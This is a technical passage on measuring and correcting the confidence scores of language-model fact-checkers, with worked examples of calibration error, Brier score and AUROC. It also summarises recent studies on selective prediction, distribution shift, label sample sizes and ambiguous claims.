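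To train a model to meet this standard, Li and colleagues gave it the same question with different parts of the evidence and counted how often it answered correctly with each. They then trained it so that the probability it assigned to "answer now" rather than "seek more information" matched that success rate. On questions that required several facts, the correlation between changes in Kimi K2.6's confidence and changes in its success rate was 0.41 when the model stated its confidence as a score and 0.63 after training. The tests covered medical diagnosis and general knowledge, not social-media claims. The method also requires a model that the operator can retrain.

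Operators who can't retrain their model can still use the test. They take claims with known answers, remove the page that settles each one, and ask the model for its verdict again. If confidence barely falls while accuracy drops, the score doesn't measure whether the evidence is sufficient.

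## Testing and correcting the confidence score

To find out whether a confidence score can be relied on, an operator has to compare it with verdicts on claims whose answers are known. Suppose a checker has judged 100 such claims and used only three scores:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

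The checker is overconfident at every level. Its average confidence is 87%, but only 74% of its verdicts are right.

### Three measures

Calibration error is short for *expected calibration error* (ECE). *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which sorts the verdicts into ten groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the verdicts:

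ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example, the error is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. GPT-4o's stated confidence had larger errors, between 0.20 and 0.40, on all three sets of claims in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*.

Grouping verdicts with different confidence scores can hide errors in those scores. Suppose a checker is right on 80% of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence and on 70% of an equal number it gives at 60%. The first score is ten points too high and the second is ten points too low. If both sets are in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the measured error is zero.

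The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = average of (c − y)²

A right verdict at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total for all 100 verdicts is 20.15, so the Brier score, which is the average, is about 0.20. The 12 confident mistakes account for more than half of the total. Lower scores are better, and a checker that always reports 50% scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

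Discrimination needs a third measure, the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means every right verdict outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict scores higher in 777 and ties in 790, so the AUROC is (777 + 395) / 1,924, or 0.61.

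### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction replaces each score with the accuracy of its group, so 95% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 50%. The last column shows what happens if the checker instead reports its overall accuracy every time:

| | Original scores | Corrected scores | 74% for every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.192 |
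| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the calibration error but doesn't change how the verdicts are ranked. Twelve of the 26 errors still have the highest score the checker gives, so the correction doesn't help anyone find them. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a correction that always maps a higher score to a higher score cannot change the AUROC. The constant score of 74% can't separate errors from right verdicts, but it still has a better Brier score than the original scores.

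Real scores take many values, so operators usually fit a curve. *Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, the temperature *T*. With *T* = 2, this replaces the odds with their square root. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. Similarly, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. These changes reduce the example's calibration error to about 0.02. *Platt scaling* adds a second number that can shift all the scores up or down.

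*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the stated score rises. In the example, it gives exactly 80%, 70% and 50%. If the middle group had been right 27 times out of 30 (90%), it would have been more accurate than the top group (80%), and the method would have merged the two at 83%. Merging creates tied scores, which can change the AUROC slightly. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but with few examples it also fits random noise.

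The calibration error in the table is zero partly because the same 100 verdicts were used to fit the correction and test it. If verdicts are right 50% of the time, a group of ten will contain exactly five right ones only about a quarter of the time. The operator needs one set of labelled claims to fit the correction and another to test it.

The first set can be small. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of correction on five open models answering maths questions, using the probabilities of the words in the final answer as confidence. Fifty labelled answers were enough for a large improvement. On a hard set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 35% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.09, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.06.

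### When the topic changes

A correction is fitted to how often verdicts with a given score were right on past claims, but accuracy at the same score can differ on new claims. If most of last year's claims had a published fact-check, verdicts at 95% confidence might have been right 80% of the time, so the correction would lower 95% to 80%. On this morning's rumours, the model may rely on a few pages that state errors confidently, report 95% confidence and be right only 60% of the time. The old correction would still lower the score only to 80%.

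Ma and colleagues fitted confidence corrections on an easy and a hard set of maths questions, then applied each to the other set. For Llama, the correction from the easy set reduced the calibration error on the hard set by 0.21, but the correction from the hard set raised the error on the easy set by 0.19. Llama got 82% of the easy questions right, so the correction from the hard set lowered its confidence far too much. Moving a correction between models could do even more harm. One fitted to a Qwen model raised Llama's error on the easy questions by 0.46.

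New claims can't be used to correct the confidence score unless at least some of them are labelled. Afrin and Shihab show this with two imaginary topics that look identical to the checker and receive identical scores. A quarter of the verdicts are right on one topic and three-quarters on the other. Any correction that uses only the claims and scores must treat both topics alike, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points on at least one of them.

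They also measured how often borrowed corrections do harm. Language models scored the correctness of answers in eight kinds of task, including maths, general knowledge and summarising. For eight small open models, the researchers fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, 448 times in all:

| Correction | Fitted on | Cases in which the Brier score got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another task | 13% |
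| Isotonic regression | Another task | 33% |
| Platt scaling | Another task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 labelled answers from the new task | 9% |

These models' raw scores were so bad that almost any correction could help. Their average Brier score was 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading model in the study, started at 0.23. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.05 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. The individual results are noisy because each task had only 40 answers, but they suggest that labelling even a few answers from the new topic is worthwhile.

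Discrimination can also fail on a new topic, and rescaling can't restore it. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) asked five models for their confidence on medical questions without letting them search. On one standard set, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.84 and Qwen3.7-Plus's was 0.87. On specialist questions, these fell to 0.54 and 0.61, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. With 200 questions per set, these figures are approximate.

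A new version of the model also needs a new test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models on multiple-choice questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, although larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration.

### Answering only above a threshold

In *selective prediction*, the checker publishes a verdict only if its score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the published verdicts. For the 100 verdicts above:

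| Publish at or above | Coverage | Errors published | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 26 | 26% |
| 80% | 90% | 21 | 23% |
| 95% | 60% | 12 | 20% |

These points form a *risk–coverage curve* when plotted with coverage on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis. This curve is nearly flat. Even after the operator withholds 40% of the verdicts, a fifth of the rest are wrong. If the scores had ranked every right verdict above every wrong one, the checker could have published 74 verdicts without an error.

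Correcting the scores helps the operator choose a point on the curve, though the curve itself stays the same. Suppose a wrong verdict does as much harm as four abstentions. Publishing is then worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Going by the original scores, the operator would publish the 80% group, which is right only 70% of the time. With corrected scores, the operator would hold it back. But leaving the threshold unchanged after a correction can drastically change coverage. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a correction borrowed from other tasks pushed so many scores below a fixed threshold of 50% that coverage fell from 74% to 37%.

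*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies selective prediction to scientific claims and medical questions. The system splits a claim into conditions and uses a separate model to judge whether the evidence supports or contradicts each one. Across six language models, declining to answer when the score was low substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage, while the choice of model made only a modest difference to accuracy. However, a claim with one obvious condition and one doubtful one can get a high score. The system counts a claim as supported only if all its critical conditions are supported, but it takes the confidence score from the condition with the most decisive evidence.

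Abstaining doesn't always reduce errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fabricated citations. One of them wrongly flagged 5.1% of genuine citations when it judged everything and 5.6% when it judged only the entries it could verify. How often a model abstains can also depend on the prompt. Rewording the prompt raised a Claude Sonnet model's share of "uncertain" answers from 2.0% to 8.7%.

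*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* compared four ways of using GPT-5.4 on 95 claims, of which 57 were true and 38 false. They covered science, history, medicine, common misconceptions and other subjects. The abstaining version could use web search, two academic search services and a tool for running code, for up to eight rounds. The last column gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better:

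| Version | Right | Wrong | Uncertain | Calibration error | Brier score | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92 | 3 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| All tools, may abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.018 |

The abstaining version does worst on all three measures, partly because of how "uncertain" verdicts are scored. The calibration error and the area under the curve count each one as a mistake. The Brier score counts it as a 50% guess, for a penalty of 0.25. On the 89 claims the abstaining version did answer, its Brier score was about 0.024, close to that of plain web search.

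Five of the six abstentions were on claims that rested on web pages, news or forums rather than stronger sources. The paper presents this as a sign of sensible caution, but the system put most of the claims in that category anyway. The test is also too small to rank the four versions. Two errors in 95 are compatible with a true error rate from 0.6% to 7.4%.

### A score based on the evidence

Rescaling one number can't improve the ranking, but adding information can. Dixit and Pandey (2026), in *R2VC*, built a fact-checker that bases its confidence on several signals:

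1. It retrieves paragraphs from a fixed copy of Wikipedia.
2. A language model with eight billion adjustable numbers writes 16 candidate verdicts, each from a random selection of those paragraphs.
3. A separate model estimates how strongly the paragraphs support or contradict the claim, and the system uses these estimates to score the candidates.
4. A simple statistical model turns the signals into a probability that the verdict is right. The signals include the score from step 3, the share of candidates that agree and the average probability of the words in the answer.
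5. If that probability is below 60%, or the score from step 3 is too low, the system answers "uncertain".

Dixit and Pandey fitted step 4 on 10,000 claims from VitaminC, a dataset built from edits to Wikipedia. They tested the system on FEVER, whose claims people wrote from Wikipedia articles and labelled supported, refuted or not enough information:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
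|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.7% | 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Without the calibration step | 77.5% | 0.031 | 0.161 |
| Language model alone | 74.5% | 0.014 | 0.095 |

Removing the calibration step nearly doubled the Brier score, but poor calibration can't explain most of that increase, because the calibration error rose by less than two points. Accuracy fell by seven points, probably because the step can change a verdict to "uncertain", which is the right answer when a claim is labelled "not enough information". The model alone already had a Brier score of 0.095, so the whole system improved the score only modestly. The correction transferred well from VitaminC to FEVER, but both datasets draw on Wikipedia, and posts about breaking news would be a harder test.

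Dixit and Pandey then classified 250 of the system's errors by hand. Retrieval failures were the most common, often because the system had found a page about a different person or thing with a similar name. These errors also had the highest confidence, since a page about the wrong Eastmere can contradict a claim as clearly as a page about the right one. Errors caused by thin or ambiguous evidence had the lowest confidence, so a threshold would catch many of them. The mix of errors in ordinary use could differ, because the researchers chose errors from across the range of confidence scores.

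### Calibration with live search

Early evidence suggested that search improves calibration. Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, let one model write queries and a second search the web and summarise what it found. They tested this on a sample of 588 PolitiFact statements, then asked the first model to rate its finished analysis from 0 to 100:

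| Model | Calibration error without search | With search | Brier score without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.132 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.124 | 0.111 |

PolitiFact was the source their system used most, so some of the improvement may come from finding the answer already published there. In another experiment, the researchers blocked PolitiFact and GPT-4 was still more accurate with search than without it, but they did not report how the block affected calibration.

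Newer results conflict. Search lowered GPT-5.4's calibration error from 0.022 to 0.010 in the 95-claim test, but one or two claims could produce that difference. In Kale's larger test, search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error from 0.08 to 0.21 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.41, though its accuracy improved. As with GPT-5 in the same test, overconfidence alone can't account for figures this high. Many right answers must have had very low confidence scores, or something went wrong in the scoring. The type of question may also explain part of the conflict, since Kale used short factual questions, while the two tests in which search helped used claims to be judged true or false.

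Even badly calibrated scores can separate good answers from bad ones. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested agents on questions that take persistent searching to answer. Among answers with 90–94% confidence, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence, and above 95% it was more than double the overall average. An operator could have used those scores to decide which answers to keep, but not as the probability that an answer was right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the confidence of agents that act in several steps is useful for ranking but needs correction before it can be treated as a probability.

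Retraining the model can improve how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Xuan and colleagues rewarded small Qwen models for right answers and penalised them for confidence in wrong ones. The models' calibration error was up to 68% lower than that of models trained only to search and answer, and their AUROC was up to 17% higher. The improvement carried over from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

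### How many labelled claims a test needs

The accuracy of each score group is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the number of verdicts in the group. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* verdicts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 60 verdicts at 95% confidence, this is 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 60), or 80% give or take 10 points. The other groups are less certain:

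| Stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48 of 60 | 80% | 70–90% |
| 80% | 21 of 30 | 70% | 54–86% |
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 19–81% |

Only the top group is clearly overconfident. In the other two, the stated confidence lies inside the interval, so the gap could be chance. The AUROC of 0.61 has an interval of about 0.49 to 0.73, so these 100 verdicts aren't enough to show that the scores beat chance at picking out errors. The precision of that estimate depends heavily on the number of wrong verdicts, and an accurate checker produces few. If a checker is right 95% of the time, it takes 2,000 labelled claims to get 100 errors.

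Narrowing the top group's margin of error to five points would take about 246 verdicts. Since 60% of verdicts fall in that group, the operator would have to label about 410 randomly chosen claims. The same precision for the group scored at 60% would take 384 verdicts, or more than 3,800 random claims. Running the checker on a large collection first and then labeling a fixed number of claims from each score group takes much less labeling. The operator must then weight each group by its real share of verdicts when calculating overall figures.

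Small samples also tend to exaggerate the calibration error, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as errors in either direction. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew samples from 771 test items. With 50 items, the estimate averaged 0.263 and typically varied by 0.038 either way. With 500, it averaged 0.240 and varied by 0.008, but samples that large overlap so much that 0.008 is too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of groups grows with the sample size, so ten groups may be too many for 100 claims.

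According to *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021), many ways of calculating the error perform similarly above about 300 examples, but none is dependable on very small samples. A few hundred labelled claims from the topic are therefore a reasonable minimum for reporting a calibration error, though 50 may be enough to improve the scores. Formal guarantees require more labels. Afrin and Shihab's method for proving that a borrowed correction has failed needs at least 1,266 per topic to keep its sampling margins within five points.

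More labels won't help if the labels are unreliable. If the reference label is wrong on one true-or-false claim in ten, a checker that is always right will appear 90% accurate, and the correction will cut its confidence to 90%. When fact-checkers disagree because a claim allows more than one verdict, the correction will reflect both the checker's mistakes and the claim's ambiguity. The operator can avoid this by testing calibration only on claims where all the fact-checkers agreed.

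## Judging ambiguous claims

A claim is *ambiguous* when its wording, its context or the evidence allows more than one verdict, so informed checkers can disagree about it even if they have all done their work properly. More searching settles some ambiguous claims but not others, so it matters why a claim is hard to judge.

### Why a claim resists a verdict

| Problem | Example | Could more evidence settle it? |
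|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Ohio is the best state" | No, someone has to say what "best" means |
| Missing context | "The senator said the earth is flat" | Yes, if the rest of the thread names the senator |
| Rounding or definition | A post says 1,000 and the source says 1,000.3 | No, someone has to decide how exact the number must be |
| Misleading framing | "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years" | Seldom, because nobody disputes the figures |
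| Thin evidence | A YouTuber delayed a video because selling his home brought his move forward | Yes, if a record exists |
| Conflicting evidence | "Tourism makes up more than 10% of Kenya's GDP", when sources give 8.2%, 10% and 10.9% | Often, by showing why the sources differ |

The Ohio example comes from Schlichtkrull and colleagues' AVeriTeC instructions, which let annotators mark a claim "too vague" only at the end of a dispute over its label. Factual claims can be vague too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim that the betting company Paddy Power had apologised for a tweet. The company had said "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", which only some readers will take as an apology.

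*Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) uses a claim about an unnamed senator to illustrate missing context, since it could refer to any senator in history. In the rounding example, also from Seo and colleagues, the extra 0.3 could matter in a laboratory measurement but not in most conversations. Definitions can cause similar ambiguity, as the word "closed" did in the Eastmere post.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a claim about US emissions. Emissions fell 12%, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an early estimate showed carbon dioxide emissions rising 3.4% in 2018. The reference label is "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", although the figures don't contradict each other. The speaker left out the rise, and more data would not decide whether that omission misleads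 people.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, five models gave verdicts ranging from true to false on the claim about the YouTuber's delayed video. A statement from him could settle it. Checkers can also differ on how much evidence is enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a claim that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The human annotators and a small model accepted evidence that identified the event. A larger model followed its instructions to require evidence of the whole claim and returned "not enough information". It did so for 59 of the 105 claims that the annotators considered supported.

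The Kenyan figures come from the same paper. All three contradicted a claim of 24%, so their disagreement did not affect the verdict. It would affect the verdict on the altered claim in the table, and the checker would have to find out whether the sources covered different years or counted different businesses as tourism. If they used different definitions, no further source can resolve the conflict.

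Annotators can often tell which claims they will disagree on. In *VeriTrail* (2025), they checked statements against a set of articles and could report that they were unsure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 on claims where no annotator was unsure and 0.38 on the rest. *VERISCORE* (2024) traces some disagreements to wording ("can" in the claim, "could" in the evidence) or indirect evidence, and others to an annotator misreading a name. The final labels do not show which of these caused a disagreement, which is a good reason to ask annotators why they were unsure.

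### Ambiguity in the benchmarks

Seo and colleagues measured how much ambiguity affects the tests used to rank models. They took 1,749 statements, each paired with a document, from 14 benchmarks and asked models to decide whether the document supported the statement. A language model had already removed statements that nobody could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation."

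Four models judged every statement. When at least one of them disagreed with the benchmark's label, another model assessed whether its reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. The 344 statements that passed all three checks went to human annotators, two for each statement:

| What the annotators found | Statements | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
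| The benchmark's label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The annotators examined 344 cases that an ordinary accuracy score would have counted as model errors. They found the model clearly wrong in only a fifth of them.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous statements and ranked nine other models again. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth. OpenAI's o1 and two open models trained to reason overtook it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. The two strongest models, o1 and Claude, agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear statements but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

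On the ambiguous statements, o1's macro F1 was 0.09, far worse than guessing. The selection method explains much of this. A statement could enter that set only if a large language model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. The corrected ranking is probably fairer than the old one, but the method biases it in favour of such models, because every corrected label moved towards a verdict that one of the four had given.

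The 9.1% is also not an estimate of how many social-media posts are ambiguous, because the initial filter discarded about 42% of the statements and nobody examined those on which all four models matched the benchmark.

The instructions had a large effect on how ambiguous statements were judged. When instructed to accept a statement that the document "strongly implied", o1 accepted 81% of the ambiguously worded statements. It accepted 55% when instructed to reject a statement if any of its information was missing from the document, and given nine worked examples. The worked examples may explain part of the difference. Operators who don't specify how much evidence is enough leave that decision to the model.

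### Five models and 997 claims

Lenz's July 2026 study shows how often current models disagree when each can search the web. It put 1,000 recent claims from users of its fact-checking platform to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Fable 5 returned no usable answer on 145 claims, so Claude Opus 4.8 stood in for it. That left 997 claims with five verdicts each, on a scale from True to False that did not allow abstention:

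| Pattern of verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 365 | 37% |
| One model dissented | 246 | 25% |
| Two models dissented | 274 | 27% |
| No majority | 112 | 11% |

The models were not unanimous on 63% of the claims. On 400 claims the disagreement was mild, with the furthest-apart verdicts only one step apart on the scale, such as True and Mostly True. On another 232 claims (23%) they were at least two steps apart, and on 34 of those one model chose True and another chose False. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, just below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally require before relying on a set of labels.

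Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Majority verdict | Claims | All five models agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Claims in the middle of the scale may be harder to judge, but the labels also cause disagreement. Mixed has a neighbouring label on each side, while True has only one neighbour. The models also use the scale differently. Gemini gave one of the three middle labels to 16% of the claims and Sonar to 56%. They agreed on only 49% of claims, the lowest rate of any pair, though they may often have found the same facts and chosen different labels. Different ideas of what "Mixed" means could produce even a two-step gap, but they are a less likely explanation for the 109 claims on which the verdicts were three or four steps apart.

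Models can disagree about an ambiguous claim without any of them being wrong, because they may be judging different readings of it. Lenz's argument that at least one model must be wrong on 63% of the claims, because only one label can be the most nearly correct, therefore doesn't hold for ambiguous claims. "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world" received one True, two Mostly True and two False verdicts. The answer may depend on whether "illegal" means that no state recognises slavery or that every state punishes it as a crime. The models also split over whether chickens existed before chicken eggs, which depends on whether a chicken egg is one laid by a chicken or one containing a chicken.

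Lenz runs a fact-checking service and so has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough, though it has published its code and the verdicts on every claim. The study has no reference labels, so it can't show which models were wrong or whether the 365 unanimous verdicts were right. Each model judged each claim once, so some of the disagreement is probably variation that a single model would show if asked again. Ten of the 5,000 answers cited Lenz's own verdict on the claim, which would have slightly reduced disagreement.

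### Confidence when models disagree

The five models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the scores were 9 or 10. How often a model was that confident depended heavily on the verdict it gave:

| Verdict | Share of answers with confidence 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| True | 92% |
| Mostly True | 49% |
| Mixed | 46% |
| Mostly False | 55% |
| False | 84% |

Lenz then sorted the claims by the lowest of their five scores. Where every score was 9 or 10, the verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims:

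| Lowest of the five scores | Claims | Verdicts at least two steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 149 | 54% |
| 7–8 | 397 | about 35% |
| 9–10 | 451 | 3% |

(The middle row follows from Lenz's other figures.) The relationship may be even stronger than it looks, because Gemini may have written 1 to mean complete certainty. All 24 scores of 1 came from Gemini, always with a verdict of True or False, and the verdicts were two steps apart on at most three of those claims. Without those 24 claims, the figure in the top row would be above 60%.

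The lowest of five models' confidence scores is a good warning sign of disagreement, but it has little practical use because anyone who has run all five can already see whether they disagree. A single model's score costs less to get but is harder to interpret. Alpha was only 0.44 for the confidence scores, and the models use the scale differently. Fable 5 gave 8 or less on about half of the claims, while Gemini almost never gave a score between 2 and 8, so an 8 is ordinary from Fable 5 but a rare sign of doubt from Gemini. A single model's verdict is also a useful warning, because other models are much more likely to disagree with a "Mostly True" than with a "True".

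None of this measures accuracy, because Lenz had no reference labels.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 against reference labels. GPT-4 Turbo was the best at detecting misinformation. Stated confidence tracked accuracy fairly well on questions about a post's content (a correlation of 0.72) and how users would engage with it (0.65). It tracked accuracy poorly on questions about personal reactions (0.38) and the author's intent (0.33), where the correlations could be due to chance.

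The weak results may reflect the questions as much as the models. A panel of 18 students supplied the reference answers on intent, and individual members agreed with the panel's consensus only about 60% of the time. The study was also small, and its published model scores are consistent with a test of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation. On such a test, labeling every post misinformation would be 72% accurate, compared with 67.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The results suggest caution about confidence scores on sarcasm or intent, but the correlations shouldn't be applied to current models.

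### When sources disagree

Disagreement between sources can also lower a model's confidence. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) gave five open models evidence from Wikipedia, Google and PubMed, a database of medical research, one source at a time. They measured confidence as the log probability the model assigned to its verdict. Confidence tended to be highest when all three sources led to the same verdict, lower when two did, and lowest when all three led to different ones. The pattern was clearer for scientific and health claims than for political ones. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper shows it only in plots. The models are also now old.

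Two sources can lead to different verdicts without contradicting each other, because one may not cover the claim. PubMed, for example, has little on elections. Llama 3.1 405B was right on 27% of AVeriTeC claims when it used PubMed and 44% when it used Google, and many of the differences probably arose because PubMed had no relevant page. Pooling these two with a third source raised its accuracy to 57%, but on a set of PolitiFact statements, pooling lowered its accuracy from 41.5% with Google alone to 32.0%. A checker should confirm that each source addresses the claim before treating different verdicts as a sign of ambiguity.

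Biswas and Uzuner's system also searches for the opposite of each claim, to find pages that contradict it. This usually improved accuracy a little, but the opposite has to actually contradict the claim. In one of the paper's examples, the system turned "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into a statement that 95% is not due to low birth weight, which means the same thing.

Contradictory evidence has more influence on some claims than on others. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had four models rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then showed each model a counter-claim and attributed it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large trial. They measured how far the model moved towards the counter-claim,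 divided by the combined strength of source and evidence:

| Model | Clearly false claims | Overstated claims | Reasonable claims in absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

All four models moved least on the clearly false claims. Moving may be the right response to an overstated claim, so these figures don't show that the models were gullible. They do suggest that the verdict on an overstated claim depends more on which pages the search returns than the verdict on a clearly false one does. The differences between models are less certain, because there were only 12 claims and each model wrote its own counter-claims.

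### Labels for missing and conflicting evidence

Overall scores on AVeriTeC are a poor measure of how well systems use its labels for missing and conflicting evidence. In the 2024 shared task, a competition with 21 entries, the winner scored 63%. An entry earned credit for a claim only if its verdict was right and its evidence was close enough to the reference evidence. About 15% of the test claims had one of the two uncertain labels, so a system that never used either could in principle have scored about 85%.

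*AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), by the team that came third, reports that all the team's prototypes had an F1 score close to zero on "Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The team trained a separate model to detect cherry-picking, but fewer than 7% of the training claims had that label, and the model failed to learn the task. The 2025 competition restricted entrants to small open models and one minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%, according to Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. That score also combines all four labels.

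Macro F1 makes it easier to see when a system neglects the uncertain labels. A system that never uses two of the four labels can't score above 0.5, however well it handles the other two. In Biswas and Uzuner's tests, the open model Phi-4 was right on 49.5% of AVeriTeC claims with evidence from Google, but its macro F1 was only 0.36. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that accuracy and macro F1 can differ by up to 20 points for the same model when some labels have more claims than others.

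A model can also use an uncertain label too often. In the bacon case, the larger model answered "not enough information" on more than half of the supported claims. Evaluators therefore need to report the precision and recall behind the F1 score separately for each uncertain label, since recall falls when a model neglects the label and precision falls when it overuses it.

Even these tests leave out some of the hardest cases. When the shared task's organisers added 1,215 claims, a fifth needed a second round of annotation because the first labels did not match. The organisers discarded any claim whose labels still differed afterwards. This makes the reference labels more reliable, but it removes claims that an operator would still have to judge.

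### Giving more than one answer

A checker can report a *spread*, which gives each label a share, instead of choosing one label. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs a model three times on each claim and uses the share of runs that return each label, so two runs of "false" and one of "true" become 67% false and 33% true.

A spread can be tested if several people have labelled the claim. Suppose two fact-checkers call a claim false and a third calls it true. Checker A reports 60% false and 40% true, while checker B reports 100% false. Adding up the squared differences from the fact-checkers' shares gives:

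A: (0.60 − 0.67)² + (0.40 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.01

B: (1.00 − 0.67)² + (0.00 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.22

The two checkers would score the same on ordinary accuracy, because both favour the majority label. The squared differences show that A came much closer to how people judged the claim.

Models can learn to produce such spreads. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained models on the full split of annotators' labels instead of the majority label. On three datasets of images and text, accuracy was as good or better, and the distance between the models' spreads and the annotators', by a standard measure, fell by 32% on average. The datasets did not involve fact-checking, where a minority label may be a mistake rather than a legitimate opinion. Training on the split would teach the model to reproduce those mistakes.

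A spread of labels also doesn't show why they differ. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with factual questions. If someone asks for an over-the-counter headache drug, a model may answer ibuprofen in some runs and paracetamol in others. Both are right, but a confidence score based on agreement between runs is low. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while its agreement-based confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. A 60/40 split on a claim could likewise mean that the claim has two reasonable readings or that the model doesn't know the answer.

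The checker can avoid this confusion by stating which reading each verdict applies to. For the Eastmere post, it could write: "The claim is true if the two branches shut for repairs since 2023 count as closed (six of twelve), but false if only permanent closures count (four of twelve)." A reader can check both parts, and an evaluator can score each as an ordinary claim. A verdict of "60% false, 40% true" would hide the fact that the dispute depends only on whether closures for repairs count.

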